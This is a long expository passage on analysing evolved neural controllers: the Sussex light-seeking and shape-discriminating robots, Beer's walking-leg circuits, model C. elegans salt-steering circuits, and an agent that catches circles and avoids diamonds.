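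With the noise back on, unit 13 can switch on or off by chance, so the robot may alternate several times between the two kinds of approach. Unit 2 still determines whether the robot approaches or spins. C1 evolved with noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, and it could still reach the centre when the team raised this limit to 0.8.

### Controllers that need their noise

Replaying a run without noise would have been misleading for some other Sussex robots. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993), in *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, studied robots that had only touch sensors and evolved under the same fitness function. Nearly all the successful networks had at least one unit with three or more excitatory loops back to itself. Each loop returns half the unit's output, so three loops multiply it by 1.5 in every cycle, and a tiny random fluctuation grows until the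 unit reaches its maximum. The calculated chance of this happening within 40 cycles, the minimum number in one step of the robot's movement, is more than 99.9%. The unit then keeps a motor running without any sensor input. If such a unit started at zero with the noise switched off, it would stay at zero, and the robot would stand still until something touched it.

A later controller used noise in a subtler way. The unit driving its right wheel received inputs totalling about 1.35, which gave an output of about 0.67, the boundary between half speed and full speed. Noise kept pushing the output back and forth across this boundary, so the robot alternated between circling and driving straight. The resulting wider path scored better than circling alone. Husbands and colleagues thought this would have been difficult to design by hand. Without noise, the wheel would have settled at one speed, and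 the recording would not have shown the mechanism. The noise-free replay of C1 is informative because the team checked that C1 still performed well without noise.

### How C2 finds the centre

C2 drives the robot backwards. Its eyes have the same 45° cones as C1's but aim 60° to either side of the midline. At the centre, the robot moves in small circles instead of spinning on the spot. C2's 16-unit network bears very little resemblance to C1's, according to Cliff and colleagues.

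The same steps of deleting, recording and replaying showed that, surprisingly, C2 was steering with its right eye alone. The left eye's unit can influence the rest of the network only through vetoes, and in the recorded runs its input never rose high enough to trigger one.

The diagram was still hard to follow, so the team simplified it further. Some units received excitation from just one other unit and only passed it on, halved and delayed, so the team could replace each with a connection of strength 0.5. They could likewise merge two parallel connections into one of strength 2. The team had fixed every connection at strength 1, but the search had in effect produced other strengths by combining units and connections.

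In the simplified diagram, C2's behaviour depends on unit 1, which had also started out as a touch unit. Enough light in the right eye makes unit 1 veto unit 15, and the robot turns tightly. Away from the centre, the turn soon points the eye at a darker view, so the veto stops and the robot drives straight. In the central zone, the view is about equally bright in every direction, so the turn continues. The robot therefore travels to the centre in a straight line interrupted by short turns, and ends up moving in a small circle.

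C2's method is almost the reverse of C1's. C1 starts to spin when the light drops, while C2 keeps turning as long as the light doesn't drop.

The team also looked for separable parts in the networks. They found no clear structure in C2, or in almost any other network they had analysed. C1 reminded them vaguely of Brooks's layered robots, because it seemed to have one layer for spinning and another that suppressed the spinning during the approach. They thought it too early to make strong claims about this.

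### What trials in a single room could not reveal

The scores alone gave no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Watching the robots would have shown that one spins and the other circles backwards, but not that one waits for darkness and the other needs light, or that one ignores its left eye. Later work showed that small neural networks trained on clock arithmetic can also reach the same answers by two different mechanisms.

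Knowing the mechanism matters most when conditions change. The 1992 paper concluded that both controllers depended on the proportions of the room, because the ratio of wall height to floor width determines how bright the centre looks. Both had evolved in a room where this ratio never changed, so both should have had trouble in rooms with different proportions. The team tested this prediction by varying the wall height from 5 to 40 while keeping the radius at 20.

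C1 failed as expected, and its performance deteriorated rapidly once the walls were lower than 15. In a room with walls of height 5, the wall takes up only about 14° of the view from the centre. Most of the cone stays white, so the drop in light that should start the spin probably never happens. Cliff and colleagues mention no similar collapse with higher walls, though a robot that waited for one fixed level of darkness should have started spinning too far out. The account of C1 may therefore also be incomplete.

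C2 kept working at every height and did better than controllers the team had evolved specifically for rooms of varying height. Cliff and colleagues acknowledge that they had "mistakenly" concluded that both robots recognised the centre by its absolute brightness. In hindsight, the 1992 description of C2 already suggested otherwise. C2 needs a place where turning doesn't reduce the light much, and every evenly lit circular room has one in the middle.

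To find out why C2 was so tolerant, the team described the robot's situation using each eye's distance r from the centre of the room and the angle φ between the eye's line of sight and the line joining the eye to the centre. For a given wall height, r and φ determine how much light the eye receives. The team could therefore map the light against r and φ, and calculate from the network's main feedback loops which way the robot was most likely to move next from each point. Following these moves across the map shows where the robot will end up.

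With walls of height 5, the map has two attractors, one of them dominant. If r and φ both stay constant while the robot moves, the robot must be circling the centre, as C2 does. The team plotted recorded runs on the same map, and the runs closely matched the calculated paths. Every wall height had at least one attractor that corresponded to nearly optimal behaviour. Husbands, Harvey and Cliff published the full analysis in *Circle in the round*. It is better evidence than the 1992 account of C2, because the team calculated the paths from the network before comparing them with the runs.

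The map combines readings from both eyes, although the earlier analysis had eliminated the left one. That analysis could leave it out because the left eye's unit stayed below its veto threshold in the runs recorded with walls of height 15. Lower walls let in more light, so the left eye may well matter there, and eliminating it may not be justified.

Cliff and colleagues attribute C2's versatility to tough selection. Noise at many levels and scoring by the worst trial favoured robust controllers, and C2's robust solution was also general. This can only be part of the reason, since C1 evolved under the same noise and scoring but failed in rooms with low walls.

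### Are evolved networks black boxes?

The team ended the 1992 paper by saying that the important achievement was that "we haven't treated the evolved networks as magic black boxes", rather than the robot's behaviour.

Matteini (2018), in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks*, is much more pessimistic. According to this review, the main drawback of evolved neural networks is that nobody knows how a finished one works internally, so people cannot test its properties or analyse it, "except on very small networks", and can only use it as a black box. Matteini recommends other kinds of controller to people who want to understand the result. A finite state machine, which moves between a limited number of named states by explicit rules, can be read directly. Networks of on-off units may also be open to analysis, since some studies suggest they can be translated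 into state machines, but all their inputs and outputs have to be converted to on-off signals.

The two positions are technically compatible, because networks of 15 and 16 units surely count as very small. But part of Matteini's claim is wrong for networks of any size. The wall-height experiment tested an important property of C1 and C2 without requiring any knowledge of their wiring. And although nobody knows at first how an evolved network works, the team found out how C1 worked by analysing it.

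The claim about size is more serious. The Sussex method relies on a person following the remaining units on a diagram, which gets much harder with hundreds of them. The map of C2 fits on a page because only distance and angle matter in an empty circular room. Describing the situation of a robot with a proper camera in a cluttered office would take far more than two numbers. Even for C2, the first explanation was partly wrong, and the team discovered this only by testing the robot in other rooms. Cliff and colleagues saw no reason why their methods, suitably extended, should not work in more complex cases, but two small networks are weak evidence for that. Their work refutes the black-box view for networks of this size but leaves the question open for larger ones, where other methods may succeed even if hand-drawn diagrams don't.

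### The gantry robot and its real camera

The gantry robot was a first step away from such simple surroundings, because its visual input came from a real camera in a real room. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes how a computer averaged 25 scattered pixels from each of the three evolved patches of the camera image and sent the network each average as a brightness between 0 and 15. The populations had only 30 members because each generation took an hour and a half to test.

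The triangle task was the last of three. The team first evolved robots to approach a wall covered in white paper, then evolved those populations further to approach a strip of white paper 22 cm wide. The best controller from this second task turned the robot until the white target filled the first patch, then drove it straight for as long as the target stayed there. It could also follow a moving white cylinder, which had never been part of its trials. Other controllers relied on incidental features of the room. When the team started them from new positions or moved the target, they tended to chase spots of reflected light on the walls.

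The analysis also showed that the best target-follower depended on a software error. The error disabled all the touch sensors and made one touch unit produce random values between 0 and 0.25. This unit fed two linked feedback loops that kept the robot turning when it faced something dark. The team did not know about the error while the robots were evolving, so nobody could have planned this part of the mechanism.

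For the final task, the rectangle and the triangle were both 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high. Husbands and colleagues offer the earlier rule, that the robot turns unless its two active patches differ, only as a crude summary. Harvey and colleagues give a more detailed account. For each combination of readings, they traced which units in the active part of the network came on and what the wheels did as a result. The robot drives straight only when the second patch is bright and the first is dark, which happens when a suitable edge lies between them. When both patches are dark, a small group of units makes the robot turn on the spot. It also turns when both patches are bright, or when only the first is bright.

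A rectangle has edges too, and the robot often locks on to one. But as the robot gets closer, the white rectangle grows in the image until it covers both patches. The robot then turns away, toward the triangle.

The triangle also grows as the robot approaches and eventually covers the first patch. But because its side leans about 20° from the vertical, and because of how the patches are placed, a very small turn makes the first patch dark again while the second stays bright. The robot therefore continues toward the triangle, only slightly off its original line. It tells the two shapes apart without comparing them, by starting toward an edge and abandoning the approach if the edge is the wrong kind.

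The wiring, the positions of the patches and the robot's observed movements together support this account. The controller behaved in much the same way from many starting points near the far wall, and when the team changed the positions of the shapes relative to each other. This makes it unlikely that the robot was simply navigating by some fixed mark in the room. *Seeing the Light* doesn't report any experiment that altered the shapes themselves. One such test would be to show the robot a leaning parallelogram whose side has the same slope as the triangle's. If the account is right, the robot should approach it.

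Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, reports that the controllers were about 80% reliable under suitable lighting and failed if someone opened the blinds or had the wrong overhead lights on. These failures fit the mechanism. The patches measure raw brightness and the units have fixed thresholds, so a change in the lighting can make a dark wall count as bright.

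The team later hung lamps above the robot that flashed at different rates, and the old controllers failed completely. Jakobi then evolved new ones in a very simple simulation. It gave wall pixels any value from 0 to 13 and pixels on the white shapes 14 or 15, while readings from the floor and ceiling were unreliable. Visually, a controller could depend only on the difference between white paper and dark wall. When Jakobi transferred the reliable controllers to the real robot, they steered it to the triangle while the lamps flashed.

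## Walking legs and a steering worm: what many evolved solutions share

The Sussex robots C1 and C2 show that two evolved controllers can do the same job in different ways, but two cases are too few to tell which features the job requires. A feature may be there because nothing else would work, or because of an accident in one run of the search. Studying a single network closely won't settle which. Researchers can find out more by running the search many times and comparing the successful results, as they have done for a simulated walking leg and a simulated worm that steers toward salt.

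### A leg with three to five neurons

In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) evolved small CTRNNs to move a simulated body with one leg. A CPG, or central pattern generator, is a neural circuit that produces a rhythm without needing rhythmic input. Animals use such circuits to walk, swim and chew.

The simulated foot is either up or down, and the leg can support the body and push it forward only while the foot is down. The leg can reach only so far back, so it must eventually lift, swing forward and start again. The fitness function was average forward speed, which doesn't reward rhythm directly, but a body with this kind of leg can't get far without repeating this cycle.

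Three motor neurons drove the leg, one for the foot and one each for swinging forward and backward. One population of networks had only these three neurons, and the others also had one or two interneurons, which connect only to other neurons. Each neuron could connect to itself and every other neuron, so a network had 15, 24 or 35 adjustable numbers, depending on size.

The state of a five-neuron network moves through a five-dimensional space, which nobody can draw. In a companion paper, the same researchers found a way to analyse this movement in pieces. At any given phase of the stride, some of a walking network's neurons switch while the others hold nearly still. The researchers defined a dynamical module as a group of neurons that switch together while their input from the rest of the network stays essentially constant.

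### How one switch sets off the next

A circuit simple enough to build by hand shows how this works. It has two copies of the self-exciting neuron described earlier, which turns on when its input rises above about 1.07 and turns off only when its input falls below about −1.07. One neuron controls the foot (on for down) and the other controls the swing (on for backward). The foot neuron receives a constant input of 2, and the swing neuron receives one of −2. The foot neuron excites the swing neuron with a weight of 4, and the swing neuron inhibits the foot neuron with a weight of −4.

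| Phase | Neuron that holds still | Input to the other neuron | What the other neuron does | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | swing, off | about 2 | foot turns on | foot comes down |
| 2 | foot, on | about −2 + 4 = 2 | swing turns on | leg pushes backward |
| 3 | swing, on | about 2 − 4 = −2 | foot turns off | foot lifts |
| 4 | foot, off | about −2 | swing turns off | leg swings forward |

After the fourth phase, the input to the foot neuron is back at 2 and the cycle repeats. When one neuron switches, it removes the attractor that was holding the other in place. Although the system is two-dimensional, the analyst only has to consider one changing neuron with a constant input in each phase.

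The same reasoning gives the length of each phase. The further a neuron's input is past the critical value, the faster the neuron switches, because just past that value its state moves slowly through the region where the attractor has disappeared. Starting from its off state, this neuron takes about 3 units of time to turn halfway on if its input jumps from 0 to 2, and nearly 12 if it jumps from 0 to 1.2.

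From this we can predict the effect of changing a connection. Weakening the inhibition of the foot neuron from −4 to −3.2 changes the neuron's input in the third phase from −2 to about −1.2. The circuit still walks, but the foot takes much longer to lift. If the inhibition is weakened further, to −3, the input reaches only about −1, which isn't enough to turn the foot neuron off, and the rhythm stops with the foot down and the leg pushed back. Somebody who knew only the circuit's normal rhythm couldn't tell how much weakening it could tolerate before it stopped walking.

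The evolved networks are harder to analyze because several neurons may switch together. If two of five neurons switch while the other three stay steady, the analyst can treat the outputs of those three as constants and plot the other two in two dimensions. Once the pair has settled, the analyst treats its new outputs as constants when studying whichever neurons switch next. The method doesn't simplify a phase where all five change at once, and it becomes inaccurate if the neurons treated as constant drift.

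Chiel, Beer and Gallagher applied this description to an evolved network to explain the length of its phases quantitatively and predict the effects of changing its parameters. They also found coordinated changes to several parameters that leave the network's overall activity essentially the same. For example, a stronger self-connection makes a neuron harder to switch, but stronger input from other neurons can make up for it.

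### What thirty walkers had in common

Beer, Chiel and Gallagher then analysed the ten best networks of each size and could divide all thirty into dynamical modules. In each network, the modules had more than one stable state, so other neurons could switch them between states. The walking rhythm was always a closed chain in which one module destabilized the next, as in the two-neuron circuit.

The connections and parameters, however, varied a great deal, as did the make-up of the modules. Many modules contained just one neuron, and in some cases the team could assign that neuron a specific job. In many networks, a module's membership changed during the stride, so a neuron might switch together with one partner in one phase and with another later.

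The team explained the variety by degeneracy, meaning that many different causes lead to the same effect. It occurs here at three levels: different parameters can produce the same neural activity, different activity can produce the same leg movement, and different movements can produce the same speed. For instance, a foot that is either up or down responds identically to all outputs on the same side of the switching threshold. Studying the network alone doesn't reveal this, and the team found they had to analyse the body's mechanics to relate neural activity to walking.

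Walking speed increased with the number of interneurons, but no clear division of labour emerged. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher concluded that there is "no compelling reason to expect" circuits to become functionally decomposable as they gain interneurons, unless something besides performance favours it. They had divided thirty networks into dynamical modules, but such a module is a piece of the activity during one phase, and it may have no separate role and no fixed membership. An analyst could therefore explain in full why the foot lifts, even though there might be no separate part that lifts it.

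### A worm with known wiring and unknown weights

Evolution can also fill gaps in what biologists know about a real nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. But Beer (2011) points out in *Computer Evolution of Chemotaxis in Model Nematodes* that biologists were still very far from knowing even which of the worm's more than 6,000 synaptic connections excite and which inhibit. He was commenting on a model that Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery had published the year before. They connected two sensory neurons and two classes of neck neuron in a way that fits the anatomy, then let an evolutionary algorithm set the unknown parameters. The algorithm selected circuits by how well they guided a simulated worm toward salt, which leads real worms to the bacteria they eat.

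Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, added the neurons in between. They searched the wiring map for paths from ASE, the pair of neurons that senses salt, to SMB, four motor neurons in the neck. With no limit on path length, nearly 90% of the worm's neurons lie on such a path. Limiting paths to three steps left 23 neurons. When they also ignored connections with only a single contact, two pairs of interneurons remained, AIY and AIZ. Encouragingly, earlier experiments that the search had not used had already linked both pairs to this kind of steering.

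The evolutionary algorithm set 20 numbers. Each simulated worm started 4.5 cm from the point with the most salt, facing in a random direction, and crawled for 500 seconds. Its score depended on how much closer to that point it was, on average over the 500 seconds, than at the start. Since the worm moves at 0.022 cm per second, even one that headed straight there would score only about 0.8.

Izquierdo and Beer ran the search 100 times and analysed the circuits from the 27 runs that scored at least 0.75. Seventeen runs failed to reach 0.5. All 27 circuits also worked when the salt had a bell-shaped distribution, as in laboratory tests, instead of the cone-shaped one in which they had evolved.

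### How a signal without a side turns the worm

The worm senses salt at practically a single point, so it can't compare the two sides of its head at once. But it crawls by bending from side to side, which sweeps its head across the surface. If the salt rises during a swing to the left, there is more salt on the left.

All 27 circuits used this in the same way. A rise in salt makes the next bend shallower, and a fall makes it sharper. If the salt rises while the head swings left, the following bend to the right is weaker than usual, and the path veers left, toward the salt. If the salt falls instead, the bend to the right is stronger, and the path veers right. A change at the far end of a swing affects parts of both bends about equally, so it doesn't turn the worm.

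How the circuit does this is less obvious, because the neurons for opposite neck muscles receive the same salt signal. They differ only in the timing of a rhythmic input, which drives them in opposite phase, so one is high while the other is low. The output function σ is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, and in the evolved circuits the steep part lies toward one side of the rhythm's range. Say one neuron is at 0 and its opposite at 5. If the salt signal adds 1 to both, the first neuron's output goes from 0.50 to 0.73, while the second's goes from 0.993 to 0.998. Half a cycle later the two have changed places, so the shared signal acts mainly on one side at a time.

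Other results from the best circuit fit this account. When the researchers changed its parameters one at a time by up to 10%, performance fell gradually. It was most sensitive to the motor neurons' self-weights and biases and to the connections from AIZ to those neurons. These parameters determine where the steep part lies and how far the signal moves a neuron along it.

### What differed between the worm circuits

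The interneurons were much less uniform. In 25 of the 27 circuits, at least one of the two AIY cells responded in opposite directions to rises and falls in salt. The other AIY cell might respond only to rises or only to falls, respond to both in the same way, or not respond at all. Every AIZ cell responded differently to rises and falls.

In the best circuit, the right AIY cell responded only to large rises. The right AIZ cell receives its only synapse from that AIY cell, yet it also responded to falls. It could do so because a gap junction, a direct electrical link, connects the two AIZ cells. Blocking this junction in the simulation dramatically changed the range of signals the AIZ cells responded to, while blocking the gap junction between the AIY cells made almost no difference. The AIZ junction mattered more than the AIY junction in 24 of the 27 circuits.

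Simulated lesions showed a similar mixture. Disabling either AIZ cell harmed steering in every circuit, but some circuits still worked without one of their AIY cells. All four motor neurons were important in 18 circuits, and at least two were important in the other nine. A biologist who studied only one of these circuits could easily have mistaken its division of labour for the way the worm steers.

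In *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, Izquierdo, Williams and Beer (2015) measured how information about the salt passes from the sensors through the neurons to the muscles in the same collection of circuits. The overall pattern of this flow during klinotaxis, the gradual steering described here, was very consistent across the circuits, although their parameters varied widely. Circuits with very different weights can thus differ much less in what those weights do.

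### What experiments on living worms found

Izquierdo and Beer proposed several experiments that would show which of their circuits, if any, resembles the worm's. Biologists had killed the left and right AIY cells together, but never just one. If killing one cell has no effect and killing the other ruins the steering, a single cell carries the signal. If killing either one does similar damage, both carry it. The models also predicted that the worm corrects its course more sharply when heading away from the salt than toward it, which nobody had yet checked in the animal.

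Experiments have since supported the steering rule. Matsumoto, Toyoshima and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal sensorimotor integration guiding salt concentration navigation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, held worms in a tiny device that left their heads free to swing, changed the salt around them and recorded a neck motor neuron. A fall in salt activated the neuron only while the neck was bending toward the belly. According to the University of Tokyo's *Follow the salt* (2024), artificially activating the neuron during that phase of the swing made the next bend toward the belly shallower. The worm therefore turns away from the side with less salt, as in the models. This evidence is stronger than a recording alone because the team also activated the neuron and saw the bend change.

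The wiring of the best 2013 circuit has matched later experiments less well. In that circuit AIY excites AIZ, but in the worm AIY inhibits it. Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, ran the search again, once without restrictions and once with this connection fixed as inhibitory. The best circuits from the two searches steered about equally well, scoring 0.855 and 0.877 on a longer test. They attribute the small difference to chance in which individuals scored best.

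In living worms, AIZ becomes more active when the salt falls. It did the same in the restricted circuit, but became less active in the unrestricted one. Measuring how well the circuits steered could not have revealed the unrestricted circuit's mistake. Both circuits still changed the bends according to the same rule, which suggests that the task determines the rule but leaves the signs of the individual connections largely open.

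The restricted circuit led to a new hypothesis about why worms raised at a lower salt concentration than the one around them head for less salt instead of more. When Hironaka and Sumi switched only the connection from the right ASE neuron to AIY from inhibitory to excitatory, their simulated worm also reversed its preference. They suggest that the living worm switches this connection by releasing more or less of a chemical messenger for which AIY has both an excitatory and an inhibitory receptor. Both this mechanism and the importance of AIY still need testing in the worm. In their reply to reviewers of *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, they argue that an experiment that removed AIY may have used too coarse a measure to show its effect on steering.

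The minimal circuit may also leave out neurons that matter. *A Gate-and-Switch Model for Head Orientation Behaviors in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a single interneuron that combines information about posture, sensation and movement to direct the head. In the models, the salt signal and the rhythm of the swing are first combined in the motor neurons. If the living worm combines them earlier, the models are right about the rule but wrong, or at least incomplete, about where the nervous system carries it out.

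### Is the collection of solutions biased?

A set of evolved circuits is not a random sample of all the circuits that would work. The search tends to find solutions that are easy to reach from random starting points, much as it kept finding robots that spun their way to a light. The set also depends on the allowed range of each parameter and the decision to analyse only the best scorers. Finding a certain kind of AIY cell in 25 of 27 circuits therefore shows how often this search arrives at one, but not how common it is among all working circuits, let alone how likely the worm is to have one.

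Evolved solutions can also share features because of the model's assumptions. Izquierdo and Beer gave the opposing motor neurons identical parameters and the same salt signal, and supplied the swinging rhythm from outside. With this setup, a change in salt can favour one side only if its effect depends on the phase of the swing. These assumptions made some version of the steering rule practically inevitable, so it is less significant that the rule appeared 27 times.

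But it also means that the rule has a reason, which applies to any circuit built this way, whether or not the search found it. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher had a similar safeguard for the walkers. Besides examining the modules that evolved, they used a combinatorial argument to list all the possible modular structures, so they could compare the evolved ones with the full set.

Independent searches also help. *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk*, from another group, uses a different selection of the worm's neurons. Of its 300 evolved models, 108 succeeded, and their steering again depended on the phase of the movement. Hironaka and Sumi add that researchers have proposed similar mechanisms for fly larvae that follow smells and zebrafish that swim toward light. The living worm is the best check, because its behavior doesn't depend on the modellers' assumptions.

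The solutions to a task do not always share one mechanism. *Circuit Motifs for Spatial Orientation Behaviors Identified by Neural Network Optimization* reports many different networks that climbed a gradient equally well, each using one of three basic designs. An analyst who had examined only a few networks might have found one design and concluded that all of them used it.

### Why an average of good circuits can be a bad one

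Averaging the 27 sets of parameters and analysing the result as the typical circuit can fail badly, even if every circuit in the average works.

A chain of neurons runs from a salt sensor through AIY and AIZ to a motor neuron. Its three connections might have weights of 10, 10 and −10 in one circuit, and 10, −10 and 10 in another. Each chain contains one inhibitory connection, so in both, a rise in the sensor's activity lowers the input to the motor neuron. Averaging the two chains gives weights of 10, 0 and 0, so no salt signal gets past AIY and the worm can't steer.

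Averaging can fail even when the connections don't have opposite signs. When a signal passes through two connections in a row, and the neurons respond roughly in proportion to their input, the strengths multiply. A circuit with strengths of 1 and 9 then has the same overall effect, 9, as a circuit with strengths of 9 and 1. Averaging each connection across the two circuits gives strengths of 5 and 5, and an overall effect of 25, so the averaged circuit loses the product that the working circuits share.

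Izquierdo and Beer avoided the problem by looking for clusters of similar solutions and analysing actual members of them. They analysed one high-scoring circuit, described how it worked in terms that could apply to others, and then checked each part of the description against the remaining 26. This takes longer than averaging, but it ensures that every circuit studied can steer.

They did average some of the circuits' responses, such as how far the worm turns after a given change in salt. This is safe as long as the circuits respond in the same direction, as they do for turning. It would be misleading for AIZ, because a rise in salt makes AIZ more active in some circuits and less active in others. The average response could be nearly flat even though every AIZ cell responds.

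## An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed the controller of a simulated agent that has to catch circles that fall toward it and avoid diamonds. This task requires telling one object from another, which a leg doesn't need to do to walk, or a worm to steer toward salt. The studies of legs and worms compared dozens of controllers, whereas this one analyses a single agent, from its outward behaviour down to the connections between its neurons.

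### The task and the best agent

The agent is a disc 30 units across that can move only left and right. One object at a time falls straight down at 3 units per unit of time, starting up to 50 units to either side of the agent. The circles are 30 units across. The diamonds are squares with sides of 30 units, standing on one corner, so they are about 42.4 units wide (30√2). Seven rays fan out upward from the agent over an angle of 30°. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input that grows as the object gets closer.

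The controller is a CTRNN with 14 neurons. Seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and to themselves, and which feed two motor neurons. The agent's sideways velocity is five times the difference between the two motor neurons' outputs. Beer made the left half of the network a mirror image of the right, which left 47 numbers for the search to set. Fitness depended only on the horizontal distance between agent and object at the end of each fall, averaged over 24 trials. A small distance earned a high score for circles and a low score for diamonds.

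Of 14 evolutionary runs with slightly different settings, seven produced agents that scored over 90%. After 80 generations, the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. Most of the drop came from a few starting positions. The agent often missed circles that started in either of two bands between the positions used during evolution, and it had trouble with both shapes very close to the midline.

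One of these failures follows from the agent's design, whatever weights evolve. Suppose a diamond starts exactly above the agent. Each ray on the left then meets it at the same distance as the matching ray on the right, so matching neurons receive the same inputs. If they also start in the same state, they stay equal, the two motor neurons cancel out, and the agent doesn't move. The diamond therefore stays centred and the inputs stay symmetrical until the diamond lands on the agent. Noise or a slight asymmetry might have prevented this, but the simulation had neither.

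### Centre, scan, then stay or leave

The agent starts in much the same way for both shapes, moving under the object and then sweeping from side to side. Under a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops. Under a diamond, the agent pauses where it would otherwise have turned back for the second time, then moves away. The scanning probably amplifies small differences between the shapes, since a single snapshot from seven rays early in the fall would hardly distinguish them.

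Beer also held objects still at various heights. At 175 and 200 units the agent centred itself under either shape, and between 100 and 150 it kept scanning, faster for diamonds than for circles. At 75 it stayed under a circle and avoided a diamond, but at 50 it did the opposite, which would be very odd if the network contained a circle detector. The reversal does no harm in normal trials, because the agent has already centred a circle or left a diamond by the time the object falls that far.

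The next tests used hybrids of the circle and the diamond, which the agent had never encountered during evolution. In every direction, a hybrid's outline lies at a distance of (1 − α) · R_circle + α · R_diamond from its centre, so the shape is a circle when α is 0 and a diamond when α is 1. As α increased, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at about 0.3. Its responses to two slightly different shapes differed most when the shapes lay on either side of this boundary. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception, and the standard example is people hearing a continuous range of speech sounds as distinct consonants. Near α = 0.85, the agent started catching again, although these shapes are almost diamonds.

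The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only in the diamond's four corners, and the top one is hidden from the agent. To find out which feature mattered, Beer tested all eight combinations of the other three corners. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent leave, while the corner pointing at the agent made very little difference. He then varied the width of lines, wedges, ellipses and diamonds, and found that the agent sorted objects mainly by width. For all four shapes, it switched to avoidance at a width of about 33.1, and the second peak in catching came at about 40.3.

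Beer also swapped circles and diamonds in mid-fall. The agent's sensitivity to a switch came and went, whereas if it had decided at one moment, a switch should have changed the outcome before that moment and not after. With a circle, a switch could change the outcome while the agent was centring itself, mostly could not during the first scan, and could again during later scans, except at each reversal. The outcome was largely fixed only by the last reversal, at about time 38. With a diamond, it was fairly fixed by the pause at about time 27 but still wavered during the final scan. The agent had almost finished carrying out its decision by the time that decision was stable, so the usual picture of deciding first and acting afterwards doesn't fit.

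### The agent and the object as one system

Beer then analysed the agent at three levels, starting with the agent and object as one system. This system has 16 dimensions, one for each neuron's state and two for the object's position relative to the agent. It has no attractors, because the object never stops falling. Beer tried many three-dimensional views of the system, and the clearest combined the object's two coordinates with the output of interneuron 9.

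In this view, the 24 trials form two bundles of paths, one for objects that start on the left and one for objects that start on the right. The bundles wind around each other as the agent scans. For circles, they cross three times, then meet a fourth time at the midline and merge, and the agent stops under the object. For wider objects, everything happens earlier in the fall and the bundles gradually unwind. By α = 0.5 they no longer meet a fourth time, so the agent avoids the object. At about α = 0.8 they start to merge at the third crossing instead, which explains why the agent catches some shapes that are nearly diamonds.

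This suggested that even wider objects should produce two more peaks in catching, as the bundles merged at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both peaks. One ran from a width of about 47.7 to 54.5, and the other began at around 59 and rose slowly. An analyst who knew only that the agent avoids wide objects would not have expected it to catch diamonds 51 units wide, so the account passes one of the four tests against hindsight, predicting unfamiliar failures.

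Beer concedes that critics could call this level "primarily descriptive". It shows that the bundles wind, unwind and merge, but not why.

### How agent and object affect each other

The second level separates the effect of the object's position on the agent's movement from the effect of that movement on the object's position. Beer imagined fixing an object at one point in the agent's field of view and calculated the state in which the network would settle. With constant input, this network's only attractors are steady states, each of which gives a constant sideways velocity. Repeating the calculation for every point produced a map of where the agent would move toward the object, move away from it, or stand still. In some regions the network had several stable states, so the agent's velocity depended on what had happened before.

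In a real trial, the object keeps moving while the network is still settling. The agent's velocity lags behind the map because neurons take time to respond, which Beer calls "neuronal inertia". This lag explains the scanning, in which the agent moves toward the object, overshoots before its neurons have caught up, turns around and overshoots again. When Beer reduced the lag by shortening the interneurons' time constants, performance dropped sharply.

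The map has a region around the midline where the agent would stand still. When a circle enters this region for the last time, the agent has too little inertia left to cross it, so it stops. For diamonds, the neighbouring regions of avoidance are larger and extend higher, and they drive the agent away before it can settle.

Geometry explains why width makes such a difference. The upper part of the still region begins where a centred object first covers the five middle rays. If the rays are evenly spaced, the outer two lean 10° from the vertical, and a diamond of width w reaches them at a height of (w/2)/tan 10°, or about 2.84w. That height is about 85 for a diamond 30 units wide and about 120 for a standard one. The standard diamond, being wider, therefore covers the five rays nearly 12 units of time earlier, when the agent is at a different stage of its scan. Because of this difference in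 timing, width can determine the outcome without the network storing a measurement of it.

Beer used the same geometry to predict where the extra peaks should begin. For objects 30 units wide, the size of the circles, the fourth crossing lies about 13.6 units below the top of the still region. He assumed that the agent would start catching only when the other crossings reached the same depth, and calculated the widths at which this would happen. The three predictions were fairly accurate, although 13.6 was the only figure he took from the circle-sized case.

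The map also explains the mistakes. Beer compared four passages through the still region. In all four, the network was heading for a state in which the agent would stand still. It got there in two of them, and the agent stopped, but in the other two the object left the region first. The outcome depended on the network's state when the object entered the region and on how the object moved after that. The confusing results of the mid-fall switches have a similar explanation. Changing the shape replaces one map with another but doesn't change the neurons' states, so its effect depends on what the agent was doing at that moment. The outer parts of the map also imply that the agent should avoid any object far enough to one side, whatever its shape, and it did.

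### Down to the neurons

At the third level, Beer asked how the network produces this map. Interneuron 10 seemed to contribute little, and he left it out of the rest of the analysis. Removing it lowered the score for avoiding diamonds only from 99.38% to 99.18%, but it lowered the score for catching circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. The explanation in terms of the other four interneurons is therefore slightly incomplete, at least for circles.

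Those four interneurons form two mirrored pairs. Interneurons 8 and 12 respond mainly to objects on their own side, and 9 and 11 to objects on the opposite side. Each moves the agent away from its own side by exciting the opposite motor neuron and inhibiting the nearer one. When an object covers the middle five rays or all seven, the sensory neurons inhibit these interneurons more than they excite them, and all four fall silent, which produces the still region. Beer calculated the movement that each interneuron would cause by itself and added the four results. The sum closely matched the map for circles. The match wasn't exact because the neurons' output function isn't linear.

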